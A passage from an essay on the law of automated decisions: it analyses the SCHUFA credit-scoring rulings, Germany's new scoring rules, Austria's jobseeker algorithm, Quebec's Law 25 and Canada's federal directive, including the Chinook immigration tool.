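Higher regional courts in Nuremberg and Munich have instead demanded specific proof that the score determined a particular decision. They noted that German law requires lenders to consider income, assets and other factors. But a lender can check all of these and still refuse nearly everyone below its cut-off score, so this duty is weak evidence of how much the score counts.

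In its *Hinweisbeschluss v. 08.09.2025* (2025), OLG München announced that it intended to dismiss another consumer's appeal. According to the editors' headnote in Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's legal database, a claimant who wants a general ban on SCHUFA's scoring must prove that a third party's decision rested decisively and exclusively on the score. "Exclusively" is stricter than "draws strongly". If courts apply the headnote as written, the agency falls outside Article 22 whenever a bank considers anything besides the score.

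The claimant may then also lose the right to an explanation. A 2025 regional court judgment published in Gesetze Bayern found no duty to explain the logic of a score where there was no automated decision under Article 22. To get the explanation, the claimant must first prove how the bank used the score, but the bank has the records and usually isn't a party to the case. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal could hold missing evidence against Uber because Uber had withheld it, whereas SCHUFA can say that it doesn't have the evidence either.

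OQ eventually won in late 2025, when the Wiesbaden court ruled that the Hesse commissioner must take action against SCHUFA. TeamBank had argued that the score was only one of many factors it considered, including income and debts. According to PPC Land, the court found that the bank relied on the score heavily enough regardless of the other factors. TeamBank requested a score for every application and used a model that SCHUFA had built specially for it with the bank's own data on past defaults. The court reasoned that a bank that needs a special model because the standard one predicts too poorly will give the result substantial weight.

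This weakens another suggestion by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, that customising a score makes the customer responsible for the decision instead of the agency. The Wiesbaden court treated customisation as evidence against SCHUFA.

SCHUFA must explain which of OQ's data it used and how, in terms specific to her, but it does not have to publish its algorithm, according to IHK Saarland's *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2026), a chamber of commerce newsletter that summarises the court's press release. The Wiesbaden court allowed an appeal, more than seven years after TeamBank refused the loan.

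### What an agency can know about its customers

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership objects that credit agencies built their businesses on the assumption that the business buying a score makes the decision and bears the legal responsibility for it. Financial regulators require this of banks, which may not outsource their obligations. Agencies typically instruct lenders in their contracts not to base a decision solely on the score.

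To take the objection further, suppose an agency sends the same score to two banks. One refuses everybody below a cut-off, while the other gives the score little weight. The agency's scoring falls under the ban in the first case but not in the second, although its work was the same. The agency cannot see what happens inside either bank, and the first may change its policy without telling anyone. A company's legal duties do not usually depend on conduct that it neither controls nor observes.

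The Court answered that only the agency can explain the score. If the duties fell on the bank alone, the applicant would have a right against a company that doesn't have the information. The agency also knows more than the objection assumes. It can require customers to disclose their cut-offs and refusal rates as a condition of sale. SCHUFA must have known a good deal about TeamBank's lending to build a model from the bank's defaults.

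A contract clause or a bank's written assurance that scores are not decisive would be weaker evidence than refusal rates. A bank that wants to keep buying scores has a strong incentive to give that assurance, and the agency has little reason to check it, because its scoring would fall under Article 22 if the scores proved decisive.

An agency could also avoid the problem by treating every score as if Article 22 applied. It would then not need to know how its customers use its scores, but it would need a legal basis for all its scoring and would have to answer more requests for explanations. SCHUFA moved in this direction in April 2025, when it announced a new score that people can calculate themselves. The score uses twelve criteria, with published points for each, instead of more than 250 possible factors. The objection is therefore less persuasive for a large credit agency than for a small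 supplier of fraud warnings, whose clients may use the same warning in dozens of ways.

### Germany's exception for scoring

In 2024 the German government tried to use the exception for national laws in Article 22(2) to authorise scoring. Its bill, published by the Deutscher Bundestag, the federal parliament, would have replaced section 31 of the data protection act with a new section 37a. CRIF, a credit agency and rival of SCHUFA, considered parts of the draft contrary to EU law, according to its entry in the parliament's lobby register, *Änderungen des §37a BDSG für mehr Rechtssicherheit* (2024). The bill stalled when the governing coalition broke up, according to vzbv's *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitäts-Scoring*.

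The next government added section 37a to an act on consumer credit. Bitkom (2026), the association of Germany's digital industry, complained that the revised draft still did not provide legal certainty and objected to its absolute ban on address data. Parliament passed the act with that ban, and the act appeared in the federal law gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), on 18 May. Section 37a was due to apply from November 2026, according to vzbv.

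Section 37a lifts the ban in Article 22(1) for scores that predict a person's behaviour in order to decide on a contract, and for credit agencies' scores of people's ability and willingness to pay. But agencies may not score minors or calculate these scores from sensitive data, age, sex, name, address, social media data or payments into and out of bank accounts. On request, they have to disclose the data and criteria they used, the weights of the most influential ones, what the score means, and who received it. People can contest a decision based on a score, give their point of view and have a person decide.

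These duties depend on what the score is for, not on how strongly a bank relies on it. Section 37a therefore replaces the question that divided the German courts with something closer to a test of purpose. Agencies also have less reason to insist that their scores are only one factor in a decision, since the section lets them calculate scores that turn out to be decisive.

The Wiesbaden court raised a legal difficulty with the old section 31. If a score is not an automated decision under Article 22, Germany cannot use Article 22(2) to regulate it, and the GDPR may leave no room for extra national rules. The Court of Justice did not have to resolve this, so an agency could still argue that section 37a cannot bind it when its customers give the score little weight. vzbv asks whether the new rules will reliably cover all external credit scores.

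The same act contains a broader rule for consumer loans. If a lender's credit check includes automated processing of personal data, the applicant can demand that a person step in, explain the check, listen to the applicant's side and review the decision. The rule omits the word "solely", so the lender cannot avoid this duty by involving a clerk in the check. It covers loans and similar financing, but not tenancies or ordinary mobile phone contracts.

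People may not understand their own score even when the formula is published. Between March and May 2026, consumer advice centres collected complaints about SCHUFA's new score. One man said he had more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts, yet scored only 695. Others had asked why their score had changed and received general explanations. vzbv selected striking cases, so they do not show how common such problems are.

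### The Austrian jobseeker algorithm

The Court's reasoning can also apply to a score that an organisation calculates for its own staff. Austria's public employment service, the AMS, began developing a statistical model in 2016 to estimate jobseekers' chances on the labour market. The AMS planned to make its advisers use the model from January 2021, according to a judgment of the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's highest administrative court.

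The data protection authority banned the system in August 2020 because it found that the AMS lacked a sufficient legal basis to process the data. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) describes the litigation that followed. The Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS in December 2020. Three years later, two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, the Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) overturned that ruling and ordered a fresh review. On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again found the system lawful. It held that advisers kept full authority to decide and could use additional information to override the algorithm. The court did not permit an ordinary appeal, although the authority could still attempt an extraordinary one.

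This result is reasonable because AMS rules tell advisers to discuss each jobseeker's wishes, career and reasons for being unemployed, which gives them information that the model lacks. But the power to override a score is weak evidence that anyone uses it. TeamBank also had full power to lend to OQ against SCHUFA's score, yet the Wiesbaden court found that it relied on the score too heavily. If AMS advisers nearly always followed the model, the SCHUFA test would point towards treating its estimate as the decision. The override rate would help to settle this, but the authority imposed its ban before compulsory use began.

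### Stages before a person looks

*Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), by Reuben Binns and Michael Veale, examined multi-stage decisions before the SCHUFA judgment. According to Mike's summary of their analysis, it is often unclear which stage is the decision, and whether to judge its significance by each outcome or by the combined effect. A court that looks only at the last step may miss earlier automated steps that had already settled the result.

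A lender's software may drop every application below the cut-off before staff review the rest. If that removes 2,000 of its 20,000 applications, the lender can say that people review 90% of them, and an inspector who visits the staff will find careful work, but nobody has looked at the other 2,000. Article 22 gives its right to each individual, so the better reading is that these applicants received solely automated decisions, however well staff reviewed the others.

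Ranking is harder to classify, because the software formally rejects no one. If an employer's software sorts 1,000 applications and a recruiter reads the top 50, the other 950 candidates are still nominally under consideration until the job is filled. *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023), which the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information issued on the day of the ruling, uses the sorting of applications as an example. It treats a software suggestion as a decision in its own right if the suggestion plays a decisive role, and says that the person who decides needs enough expertise and time to question it. This is one regulator's view, and the Centre for Information Policy Leadership wants courts to confine the judgment to credit scoring on similar facts, partly because fraud and cyber-attacks require immediate automated responses.

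A process can also consist of many small filters. If five automated checks each remove 10% of the remaining candidates, about 590 out of 1,000 are left, and no single check has removed more than 100 people. Mike argues that regulators and courts may assess such steps together, especially if an organisation divided the process to avoid an obvious moment of decision. The SCHUFA judgment indirectly supports this, since the Court refused to let organisations avoid Article 22 by dividing the work. But its test depends on how strongly someone relies on one particular score, and in a chain of five modest filters, the reliance on each may be weak.

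## Quebec's Law 25 and decisions made exclusively by machine

Law 25, which Quebec adopted in 2021, has almost the same trigger as Article 22 of the GDPR but imposes lighter duties. Organisations may automate decisions about people as long as they tell them so, explain the result on request and let them respond. These duties have applied since September 2023, to businesses under section 12.1 of the private-sector privacy act and to public bodies under section 65.2 of the act that governs their documents and personal information.

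### The wording and the duties

Quebec's privacy statute for businesses is the *Act respecting the protection of personal information in the private sector* (Légis Québec, 1993, as amended). Its section 12.1 applies when a business uses personal information to make what the official English text calls "a decision based exclusively on an automated processing of such information". The French phrase is "décision fondée exclusivement sur un traitement automatisé", and the reform published in the Gazette officielle du Québec (2022) uses it for both businesses and public bodies. Neither act defines "exclusively".

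A business must tell the person that the decision was automated no later than when it informs them of the decision. If the person asks, it must also tell them what personal information it used, the reasons and the main factors and parameters behind the decision, and that they can have the information corrected. It must let the person submit observations to an employee "in a position to review the decision". For example, a rejected loan applicant could find out that the software counted a repaid debt as unpaid, have the error corrected and ask an employee to look again. However, the section does not expressly require the employee to reconsider the case or reply.

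Public bodies have similar duties under section 65.2. According to the Gouvernement du Québec's checklist, *Décision fondée exclusivement sur un traitement automatisé de renseignements personnels*, public bodies must also tell people about the right to submit observations, and whom to contact, by the time they announce the decision. Section 12.1 does not expressly require businesses to mention that right in the notice, so some applicants may never learn they have it.

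### No ban and no threshold for harm

Section 12.1 does not prohibit automated decisions, so a Quebec lender can automate its refusals without relying on any of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR. The section also applies whether or not a decision has legal or significant effects. In Amsterdam, Uber drivers lost their claim about ride allocation partly because they did not prove that a missed ride affected them enough. Under section 12.1 they would not have needed to prove this, but they would still have had to show that allocating a ride is a decision.

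Section 12.1 is equally broad about technology. The law firm Torys (2022) describes automated decision-making as ranging from a simple check on whether a piece of information exists to complex AI, and nothing in the section excludes the simple checks.

Some organisations have interpreted this broad wording narrowly. IAB Canada, an advertising trade body, advised firms in its *Notification des traitements automatisés/intelligence artificielle* (2022) to concentrate on advanced technology and decisions with significant effects. A business that follows this advice may leave out decisions that the section covers, though the advice is understandable because a literal reading might require a notice for trivial choices, such as which customers receive a discount code. The government's checklist is closer to the statute because it requires some effect on the person, but not a significant one.

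Quebec's rule therefore applies only to decisions made exclusively by machine, but it applies to them whatever the stakes. A lender cannot avoid it by arguing that a decision is too minor, so the most obvious way to avoid it is to add a person to the process.

### Penalties

The Commission d'accès à l'information (CAI), Quebec's regulator for privacy and access to information, enforces these rules. A business that fails to inform people or to let them submit observations risks an administrative penalty of up to $10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. For an individual, the maximum is $50,000. The act also allows fines of up to $25 million or 4% of turnover, but section 12.1 does not appear in its list of offences. A business could still face one of these fines if it disobeyed an order from the CAI or gave false information to an inquiry. Courts must also award punitive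 damages of at least $1,000 when a business infringes a person's rights intentionally or through gross fault and causes an injury.

A business may avoid the administrative penalty even after the CAI catches it. The CAI must first send a notice of non-compliance and let the business respond. The business can then offer an undertaking to correct the failure, which may include a payment. If the CAI accepts the undertaking and the business keeps to it, the CAI can no longer impose an administrative penalty for the same conduct. The CAI also loses that power two years after the failure, and a person who was not told about the automation may not discover it in time.

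The Commission d'accès à l'information (CAI) has limited means of finding such cases itself. It has a budget of $12.2 million and 92 authorised full-time posts for 2026–27, up from $8.3 million and 73 posts in 2021–22, according to *Transparence et vie privée* (2026), the abridged version of its five-year report. The same money and staff also have to cover disputes over access to public documents, and the CAI considers them insufficient.

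Employees could report cursory reviews, because a clerk who confirms refusals all day knows how little time each one takes. The act allows anonymous complaints and forbids reprisals against people who complain in good faith. The CAI can also demand documents to check whether a business complies, and these could include records of how quickly clerks confirmed refusals.

### The cost of complying and the cost of a click

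Invented figures show how the lighter duties change the lender's incentive. Suppose the lender from the earlier example operates in Quebec, with the same 20,000 applications a year and the same staff costs, now in dollars. Notices and explanations cost it $30,000 a year. Staff spend half an hour on each of the 1,000 observations that applicants submit, which costs another $20,000. Compliance therefore costs $50,000 a year, compared with $200,000 for proper review and about $4,400 for having staff click through the applications.

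At these prices, the lender has no reason to pay for proper review just to escape the law. It will choose between complying and clicking. Clicking saves about $45,600 a year, far less than the European lender saved, so avoidance is less tempting. If the lender expected the full $10 million penalty, a yearly chance of about 0.46% of incurring it would make compliance cheaper. But if it expects to settle its first case with an undertaking and no payment, the expected penalty is close to zero until the CAI catches it again.

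A business that wants to keep the workings of its fraud software secret, as Uber does, might pay for a nominal human sign-off to avoid section 12.1, even if doing so saved no money.

### The Bill 64 debate

Before the law passed, the Commission d'accès à l'information (CAI) questioned the limited scope that "exclusivement" would give the new rules. Its brief to the legislature, *Projet de loi no 64, Loi modernisant des dispositions législatives* (2020), warned that organisations could get around the rules by having a person carry out a minimal part of an otherwise automated process. The CAI recommended deleting "exclusivement" from both sections.

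Without the word "exclusively", the rules would have applied to any decision "based on" automated processing. They would clearly have covered the lender's clerk, and perhaps also a loan officer who studies the whole file and gives the software's score some weight. The CAI did not propose a threshold to replace the word, so courts would have had to decide how far a decision must rest on the software. Businesses might have argued about the word "based" instead, as German lenders and credit agencies now argue about how strongly a bank relies on a score. But a lender could no longer have avoided the rules merely by showing that a person was involved.

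In the same recommendation, the CAI also asked that people be able to submit observations to public bodies as well as businesses. The original bill gave them this chance only with businesses, but the final law covers both. The CAI also wanted organisations to carry out an algorithmic impact analysis, covering effects on all fundamental rights, before they automate decisions. The government's checklist recommends such an analysis but does not present it as a legal duty.

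In February 2021 Quebec's human rights commission, the Commission des droits de la personne et des droits de la jeunesse, called for rights to contest automated decisions and demand human intervention. These rights would have helped people after an automated decision, but organisations could still have claimed that a clerk made the decision.

The National Assembly approved the bill in principle by 120 votes to 0 in October 2020 and adopted it by 116 to 0 on 21 September 2021, according to the Assemblée nationale du Québec. These votes were on the whole bill, so they do not show why members kept the word "exclusively". Members may have wanted to stay close to the GDPR, or to spare businesses that use software only as an aid.

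This history could support opposite readings of "exclusively". A business could argue that the legislature kept the word despite the CAI's warning, and so accepted that a small human contribution takes a decision outside the law. An applicant could reply that the legislature had no need to change the word, because the EU's data protection authorities had already decided in 2018 that token human involvement did not take a decision outside similarly worded rules. The applicant's argument fits the purpose of the rules better, because an applicant learns nothing from a clerk's click about how the software reached its result.

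### How advisers and the government read "exclusively"

Advisers to businesses often take "exclusively" literally. *Law 25*, Caron's article for the accounting and advisory firm Raymond Chabot Grant Thornton, defines the decisions as those made "without any human involvement". IAB Canada read the word in much the same way, though it offered its advice as recommendations until the CAI or the government provided more guidance. On this reading, one click by a lender's clerk is enough to take a decision outside the definition.

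Torys also says that section 12.1 covers only exclusively automated decisions. But the firm describes the reform as giving people rights over decisions made "without independent human judgment", and a clerk who confirms every refusal exercises no such judgment.

The government's checklist supports a stricter approach, treating a decision as exclusively automated if no human intervention has "répercussions réelles", or real repercussions, on it. A decision with only nominal human sign-off would still count as exclusively automated, much as under the European guidelines. The checklist concerns section 65.2 and does not bind a court, but a court would need a good reason to give the same phrase a different meaning in section 12.1. The checklist does not explain how to prove a real effect, for example from the reviewer's time, authority or override rate.

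Mondaq's *Algorithmic Scoring and the CJEU Decision on SCHUFA*, a law firm's commentary, considers the EU court's SCHUFA judgment relevant to section 12.1. If a Quebec court followed the judgment, a credit agency's score could itself count as an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it. The court would not have to ask whether the score significantly affected the applicant, but it would have to decide whether an agency that only sells a score "renders" a decision.

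No CAI guidance or ruling from 2025 or 2026 appears to settle the meaning of "exclusively". The CAI's 2026 report makes 74 recommendations, and none of those on privacy proposes changing the word. In the report, the CAI again asks for an algorithmic impact analysis, this time for AI systems intended to make automated decisions about people, and calls for a central register of the algorithms that public bodies use. A register could include systems that only advise officials, which section 65.2 leaves out. Such systems are part of the government's plans. Obvia's *Encadrer l'usage de l'IA dans les services publics* (2026), a brief from a research observatory, lists decision support among the intended uses of AI in Quebec's public services.

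The CAI also recommends reserving administrative penalties for breaches it can prove objectively, which could make section 12.1 harder to enforce. A missing notice is easy to prove, but the notice is due only if the decision was exclusively automated. If that depends on whether a clerk's review had a real effect, a business could argue that the breach is too subjective for a penalty. The legislature could prevent this by listing objective signs of a nominal review, such as a reviewer who never opens the file.

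The legislature can soon reconsider the wording. A parliamentary committee will study the report and hear interested parties, according to the Commission d'accès à l'information (2026). The committee must consider whether to amend the private-sector act within a year of receiving the report, as that act requires.

### A résumé filter

Suppose an employer in Quebec receives 1,000 job applications. Its software rejects 800, and a recruiter reads the other 200. Section 12.1 gives its rights to "the person concerned", so, as under Article 22, the recruiter's work on the 200 should not count as human involvement in the 800 rejections. On that reading, the rejections are exclusively automated even if "exclusively" means "without any human involvement".

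The employer can change the result by involving the recruiter slightly more. Whether this works depends on how a court reads "exclusively".

| What happens to the 800 applications | If any human involvement is enough to escape | If the involvement must have a real effect |
|---|---|---|
| The software rejects them and sends the emails | Covered | Covered |
| The recruiter rejects all 800 with one click, without opening them | Not covered | Covered |
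| The recruiter glances at each one but always follows the software | Not covered | Probably covered |
| The recruiter reads each one and reinstates some applicants | Not covered | Not covered |

If the software only ranks the applications and the recruiter stops reading after the top 200, the case is as hard to classify under Law 25 as under Article 22, however a court reads "exclusively".

Complying openly would take the employer little work. It could add a sentence to the 800 rejection emails, and if 40 applicants submitted observations that took fifteen minutes each to review, the recruiter would spend ten hours on them. Reading all 800 résumés for two minutes each would take almost 27 hours. The bulk click takes a few seconds, so it remains the easiest option for an employer that expects no penalty.

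If a court awarded each of the 800 applicants the minimum of $1,000 in punitive damages, the employer would owe $800,000. But the applicants would first have to show that the infringement was intentional or resulted from gross fault, and that it injured them. Injury would be hard to prove for people who might not have got the job anyway.

Section 12.1 requires the notice "not later than" the moment when the business informs the person of the decision. An employer that never replies to unsuccessful applicants could also argue that this moment never arrives, so it owes them no notice. An applicant could answer that the business must give the notice in any case and that the phrase only sets a deadline. The applicant's reading is more sensible, because otherwise an employer could avoid the notice by telling applicants nothing.

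## Canada's federal directive and systems that assist officials

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which applies to the federal government, defines an automated decision system as technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". The directive therefore covers a system that only advises an official, however carefully the official considers the advice. Quebec's Law 25, by contrast, covers only decisions made "exclusively" by machine, so a recruiter who rejects 800 job applicants with one click may take those rejections outside the law.

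The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees federal spending and management, launched the directive in March 2019, and new systems have had to comply since April 2020. The directive applies to federal departments, not companies, so it does not cover a bank that scores loan applicants. It is also weaker than a statute. In *Directive*, an article in the law journal Lex Electronica, Mabkhout describes such instruments as important guides to officials' discretion that lack a truly binding legal status. Under the directive's 2023 text, a department that breaks the rules faces whatever measures the Treasury Board considers appropriate under the Financial Administration Act. The text sets no fines and gives applicants no right to compensation.

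### The five conditions

The directive applies only to systems that meet five conditions. The table summarises them from the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, last updated in June 2025.

| Condition | Examples inside | Examples outside |
|---|---|---|
| A covered department uses the system | About 97 federal institutions, including National Defence | Canada Revenue Agency, Canadian Armed Forces |
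| The department developed or bought it after 1 April 2020 | New systems, and older ones after a significant change | Older systems that have had only maintenance and security patches |
| It plays a part in an administrative decision | Permits, benefits, hiring, investigations | Research, programme evaluation |
| It assists or replaces judgment | Scores, recommendations, summaries about a client | Cost calculations from published prices |
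| It is in production | Full use, and pilots that affect real clients | Tests on sample data |

An administrative decision is one that an authorised official makes under legal powers and that affects someone's rights, privileges or interests. The directive also covers systems that only assist with such a decision, whether by giving an officer a score, recommendation or summary at any stage or by settling one intermediate question in a longer process. If a federal department used the earlier lender's software for a loan programme, the directive would apply whether the clerk clicked "confirm" or spent fifteen minutes on each file. The guide's examples also include résumé-screening tools that select candidates for interview, so a federal employer could not avoid the directive by involving a recruiter.

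The fourth condition does not depend on how advanced the technology is. A simple set of rules can meet it if staff wrote the rules from their own experience and judgment. Software that enforces a minimum age of 18 set by regulation does not meet it, because an official applying that rule would have nothing to judge. The distinction is harder to draw for tools that sort files. The directive covers sorting applications by complexity using criteria the machine has defined, but not sorting them by province of residence under a rule in legislation. Sorting files by rules that a department's officers devised falls somewhere between these two examples.

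### The amendments of 2023 and 2025

In April 2023 the Treasury Board extended the directive to internal services such as hiring, performance management and the security screening of employees. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) also required departments to publish their risk assessments, and the findings of any expert review, before launching a system. According to a Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat summary of the earlier consultation, most participants wanted the directive to state clearly that it covers any automated system likely to influence an administrative decision. The 2023 text covers systems used for an administrative decision or for "a related assessment about a client". A fraud score can be a related assessment even if an officer decides how to act on it.

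A second round of amendments followed in June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes their aims as greater transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring. Under a November 2024 draft of the amendments, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), departments would record each time a person overrode the system, which is the kind of evidence Uber lacked before the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. Departments would then use those records to find and correct problems.

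The draft also required a senior official to approve each risk assessment and, before launch, to send the Secretariat a summary of how the system met the directive. The purpose was to "increase and verify" compliance, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024).

The amendments the Treasury Board adopted may differ from this draft. One proposal was to end the exclusion of agents of Parliament, such as the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner. The first edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) still mentioned that exclusion, but the 2025 edition does not.

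### Scoring a system's impact

Before a department launches a covered system, it must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire that produces a risk score. Staff fill it in when they start designing the system and again before they put it into use. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce that risk, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026.

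The risk questions are worth up to 169 points. Data accounts for 55 of these and the effects on people and the environment for 52. The rest cover the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8). The questions about protective measures, such as consultation, audit trails and privacy safeguards, are worth up to 77 points. A department that earns at least 80% of those points may deduct 15% from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, places the system on one of four levels. The duties in the table come from the 2023 text.

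| Level | Score | Outside review | Who may make the final decision | Special approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | None | The system | None |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | One expert, or a journal article | The system | None |
| III: high | 51–75% | One expert, or a journal article | A person | The department's deputy head |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | Two experts, or a journal article | A person | The Treasury Board |

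Suppose a department builds software that scores small businesses for a grant, and staff give the software 12 points for the project, 9 for the system, 8 for the algorithm, 5 for the type of decision, 28 for impact and 28 for data. The total is 90 out of 169, or 53%, which is Level III. A person would have to make every final decision, and the deputy head, the department's most senior official, would have to approve the system.

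The staff then score their protective measures at 62 out of 77, or 80.5%. This earns the deduction, which lowers the risk score to 76.5 points, or 45%. The system is now at Level II and may refuse grants without an official's involvement. With 61 points for protective measures, or 79.2%, it would have stayed at Level III. The deduction can move any system with a raw score between about 51% and 59% from Level III to Level II.

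The deduction encourages departments to consult people and keep audit trails, which may actually reduce the risk. But the department that wants to launch the system also answers the questions and calculates the score. The Secretariat maintains the questionnaire, helps departments interpret it and oversees compliance. A Level I result also exempts the system from the outside review that might have shown the score to be too low.

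Another weakness is that the instructions tell staff to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious on the questions about protective measures, because the department gets fewer points. But on the risk questions, a team can benefit from not knowing the answer, because it can score lower if it has not found out whether a harm is reversible than if it has investigated and found the harm permanent.

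The immigration department had published seven assessments by late 2023 and had scored all seven systems at Level II, according to Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a member of Parliament. The systems included tools for refugee sponsorship, visa triage and detecting patterns of fraud. That such different tools got the same score raises the suspicion that staff aimed for Level II, the highest level at which a system may decide alone. The scores could also be innocent, since Level II covers a quarter of the scale and the department says that its tools approve straightforward applications and never refuse anyone, which would limit the harm they could do.

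Researchers could test for inflated or deflated scores by looking for a cluster of assessments just below 51%, much as economists studied French firms with 49 employees. They would need assessments from many departments, because the immigration department's seven are far too few to show much. Low scores can also be reasonable. One assessment in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gave 30 points and Level I to a model that finds employment insurance files for which a recalculation would change nothing. Officers still do the recalculation if a client asks about such a file.

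The directive requires human involvement at Levels III and IV, although that involvement does not exempt a system. A department could therefore meet the letter of the requirement with an official who, like the lender's clerk, confirms everything. The 2024 draft addressed this by requiring people at those levels to review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness. Combined with records of overrides, this requirement would make a nominal sign-off easier to detect, if somebody examines the records.

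### Old systems, pilots and excluded institutions

Adding a human reviewer does not take a system outside the directive, so departments that want to avoid the directive's duties have to rely on one of its other conditions. The simplest is when the system was developed. The Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department*, an undated list of the immigration department's tools, includes the software for electronic travel authorizations. This software is among the most automated tools on the list because it gives some travellers final approval without an officer, but the department marks an assessment as "Not required" because it developed the software before the requirement existed.

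This exemption should cover fewer systems as departments replace or change old ones. Under the scope guide, a system loses the exemption if the department improves its analytical capabilities, applies it to different clients or uses it for another service. Maintenance, minor retraining and a move to cloud hosting do not end the exemption. A department could therefore keep it by changing a system in small steps and describing each one as maintenance. A department could also avoid an assessment by keeping outdated software, which might be worse for applicants than a new system.

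A department cannot avoid the directive by calling a system a pilot if its output contributes to decisions about real clients. The Treasury Board Secretariat followed this rule when it published an assessment of a staffing pilot called Knockri in February 2024, according to the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal*. In late 2025, the immigration department started a two-year pilot of GeoMatch, a tool that suggests where in Canada newcomers might do best economically. The department says that using GeoMatch is voluntary and that the tool influences no administrative decision. If that is accurate, GeoMatch is outside the directive and would be even if it were not a pilot.

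Departments have little control over which institutions the directive excludes. The Canada Revenue Agency, for example, is excluded because of its founding legislation, which matters to taxpayers because the agency makes decisions about nearly every adult in the country. The directive also does not cover national security systems, although under the guide, departments should still follow as many of the requirements as security allows. Officials describe this category as broad and their approach to it as evolving, so a department that screens travellers or applicants may have some choice over whether to classify its system as a national security system.

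A department can also request an exception. It must name the requirement it cannot meet and explain why, and two senior officials must approve the request before it goes to a government review board. This process creates a record, which may not exist when a department quietly decides that the directive doesn't cover a tool.

### Chinook

The best-known dispute about whether software takes part in a decision is over Chinook, a tool used by Canada's immigration department. According to Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Processing aids*, the department introduced this Excel-based tool in March 2018 for temporary residence applications, such as visitor visas and study permits. Chinook can assign a batch of applications to an officer. It shows each applicant's details in one window, so the officer doesn't have to wait for several screens to load in the main case system. The officer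 prepares the decision in Chinook, with reasons for any refusal, and the tool transfers both to the main system.

Immigration lawyers learned about the Chinook processing tool in 2021, when the department described it in an affidavit. According to *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools* (Mach, 2026), Abigail Ocran had argued in court that the reasons for refusing her a study permit were contradictory and strange. *Immigration minister defends use of Chinook processing tool* (Hemmadi, 2022) reported that officials had built Chinook without legal oversight.

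Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada defended Chinook in *CIMM* (2024), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, by saying that the tool contains no AI and no decision-making algorithm, that an officer always decides, and that it does not make reviews less thorough. The department repeated in *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a note prepared for the minister, that Chinook neither makes nor recommends decisions.

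Much of this defence would work under Quebec's law but is irrelevant to the directive, which covers tools without AI and applies even if an officer makes every decision. The remaining claim, that Chinook only displays information, has some merit. If every display counted as assisting judgment, the directive would cover ordinary databases and perhaps even PDF readers.

But Chinook does more than reproduce the file. Officers can enter indicators that warn colleagues about a trend or a particular concern, and keywords that mark applications for faster processing, such as those from people travelling to a wedding. Chinook also shows notes from other automated tools. Under the scope guide, a system partially automates a decision if it gives the officer an assessment, a summary or other information during the process. At least the parts of Chinook that handle warnings and automated notes seem to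 fit that description.

Critics focus on how this selection affects officers' decisions. Karina Juma, an immigration lawyer who co-founded a group that monitors such tools, told Mach that presenting information in a way that leads an officer to a different outcome amounts to a recommendation. Bellissimo (2026), another immigration lawyer, objects that the department avoids scrutiny by describing its systems as mere assistance, even though tools such as Chinook structure what officers see.

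The department reports that Chinook has raised the number of applications processed by up to 35%, depending on the office. If staff hours stayed the same, a 35% increase means officers spent about 26% less time on each application. A small study of overseas offices in December 2020 found an efficiency gain of 18–30%. The department attributes the gain to faster access to the same information. Shorter loading times don't harm applicants, but assessments could be less fair if officers also stopped opening supporting documents.

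Neither side has published the figures that would settle this, such as how often officers open the original documents or how refusal rates changed for comparable applicants. Lawyers have pointed out that refusals rose after the department introduced Chinook, but the applicants and the department's policies may also have changed. The department does not keep overall statistics on indicators and keywords, so it cannot easily show how often a warning precedes a refusal. It had 2.1 million applications pending at the end of 2025, which gives it a strong reason to value speed.

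Even if Chinook assists judgment, the department could argue that the tool is exempt because it predates April 2020. The department has since updated it several times and has been testing a cloud version with the same functions. Moving the tool to the cloud would not end the exemption, but adding analytical functions or using it for new groups of applicants would.

After recommendations from a parliamentary committee, the department agreed to carry out an Algorithmic Impact Assessment of Chinook. Its February 2024 briefing still gave the expected completion date as fall 2023, and its undated list of tools describes the assessment as "In progress". The 2026 note states that the department carries out assessments for all automated systems that support officers' decisions, but mentions none for Chinook. The department may regard this one as voluntary. According to its list, a tool needs an assessment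 only if it recommends or makes an administrative decision, a narrower test than the guide's. On that basis, the department exempts several tools that distribute applications among officers, including one for study permits.

### What the Federal Court has decided about Chinook

Applicants have challenged Chinook in the Federal Court by contesting individual refusals. Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, review five of these cases. In *Haghshenas*, the applicant argued that AI had contributed to the refusal of his work permit. The judge found that an officer had made the decision, and held that the use of AI does not determine whether a decision is reasonable. The applicant in *Raja* lost because he had no evidence that Chinook had caused the officer to overlook anything important.

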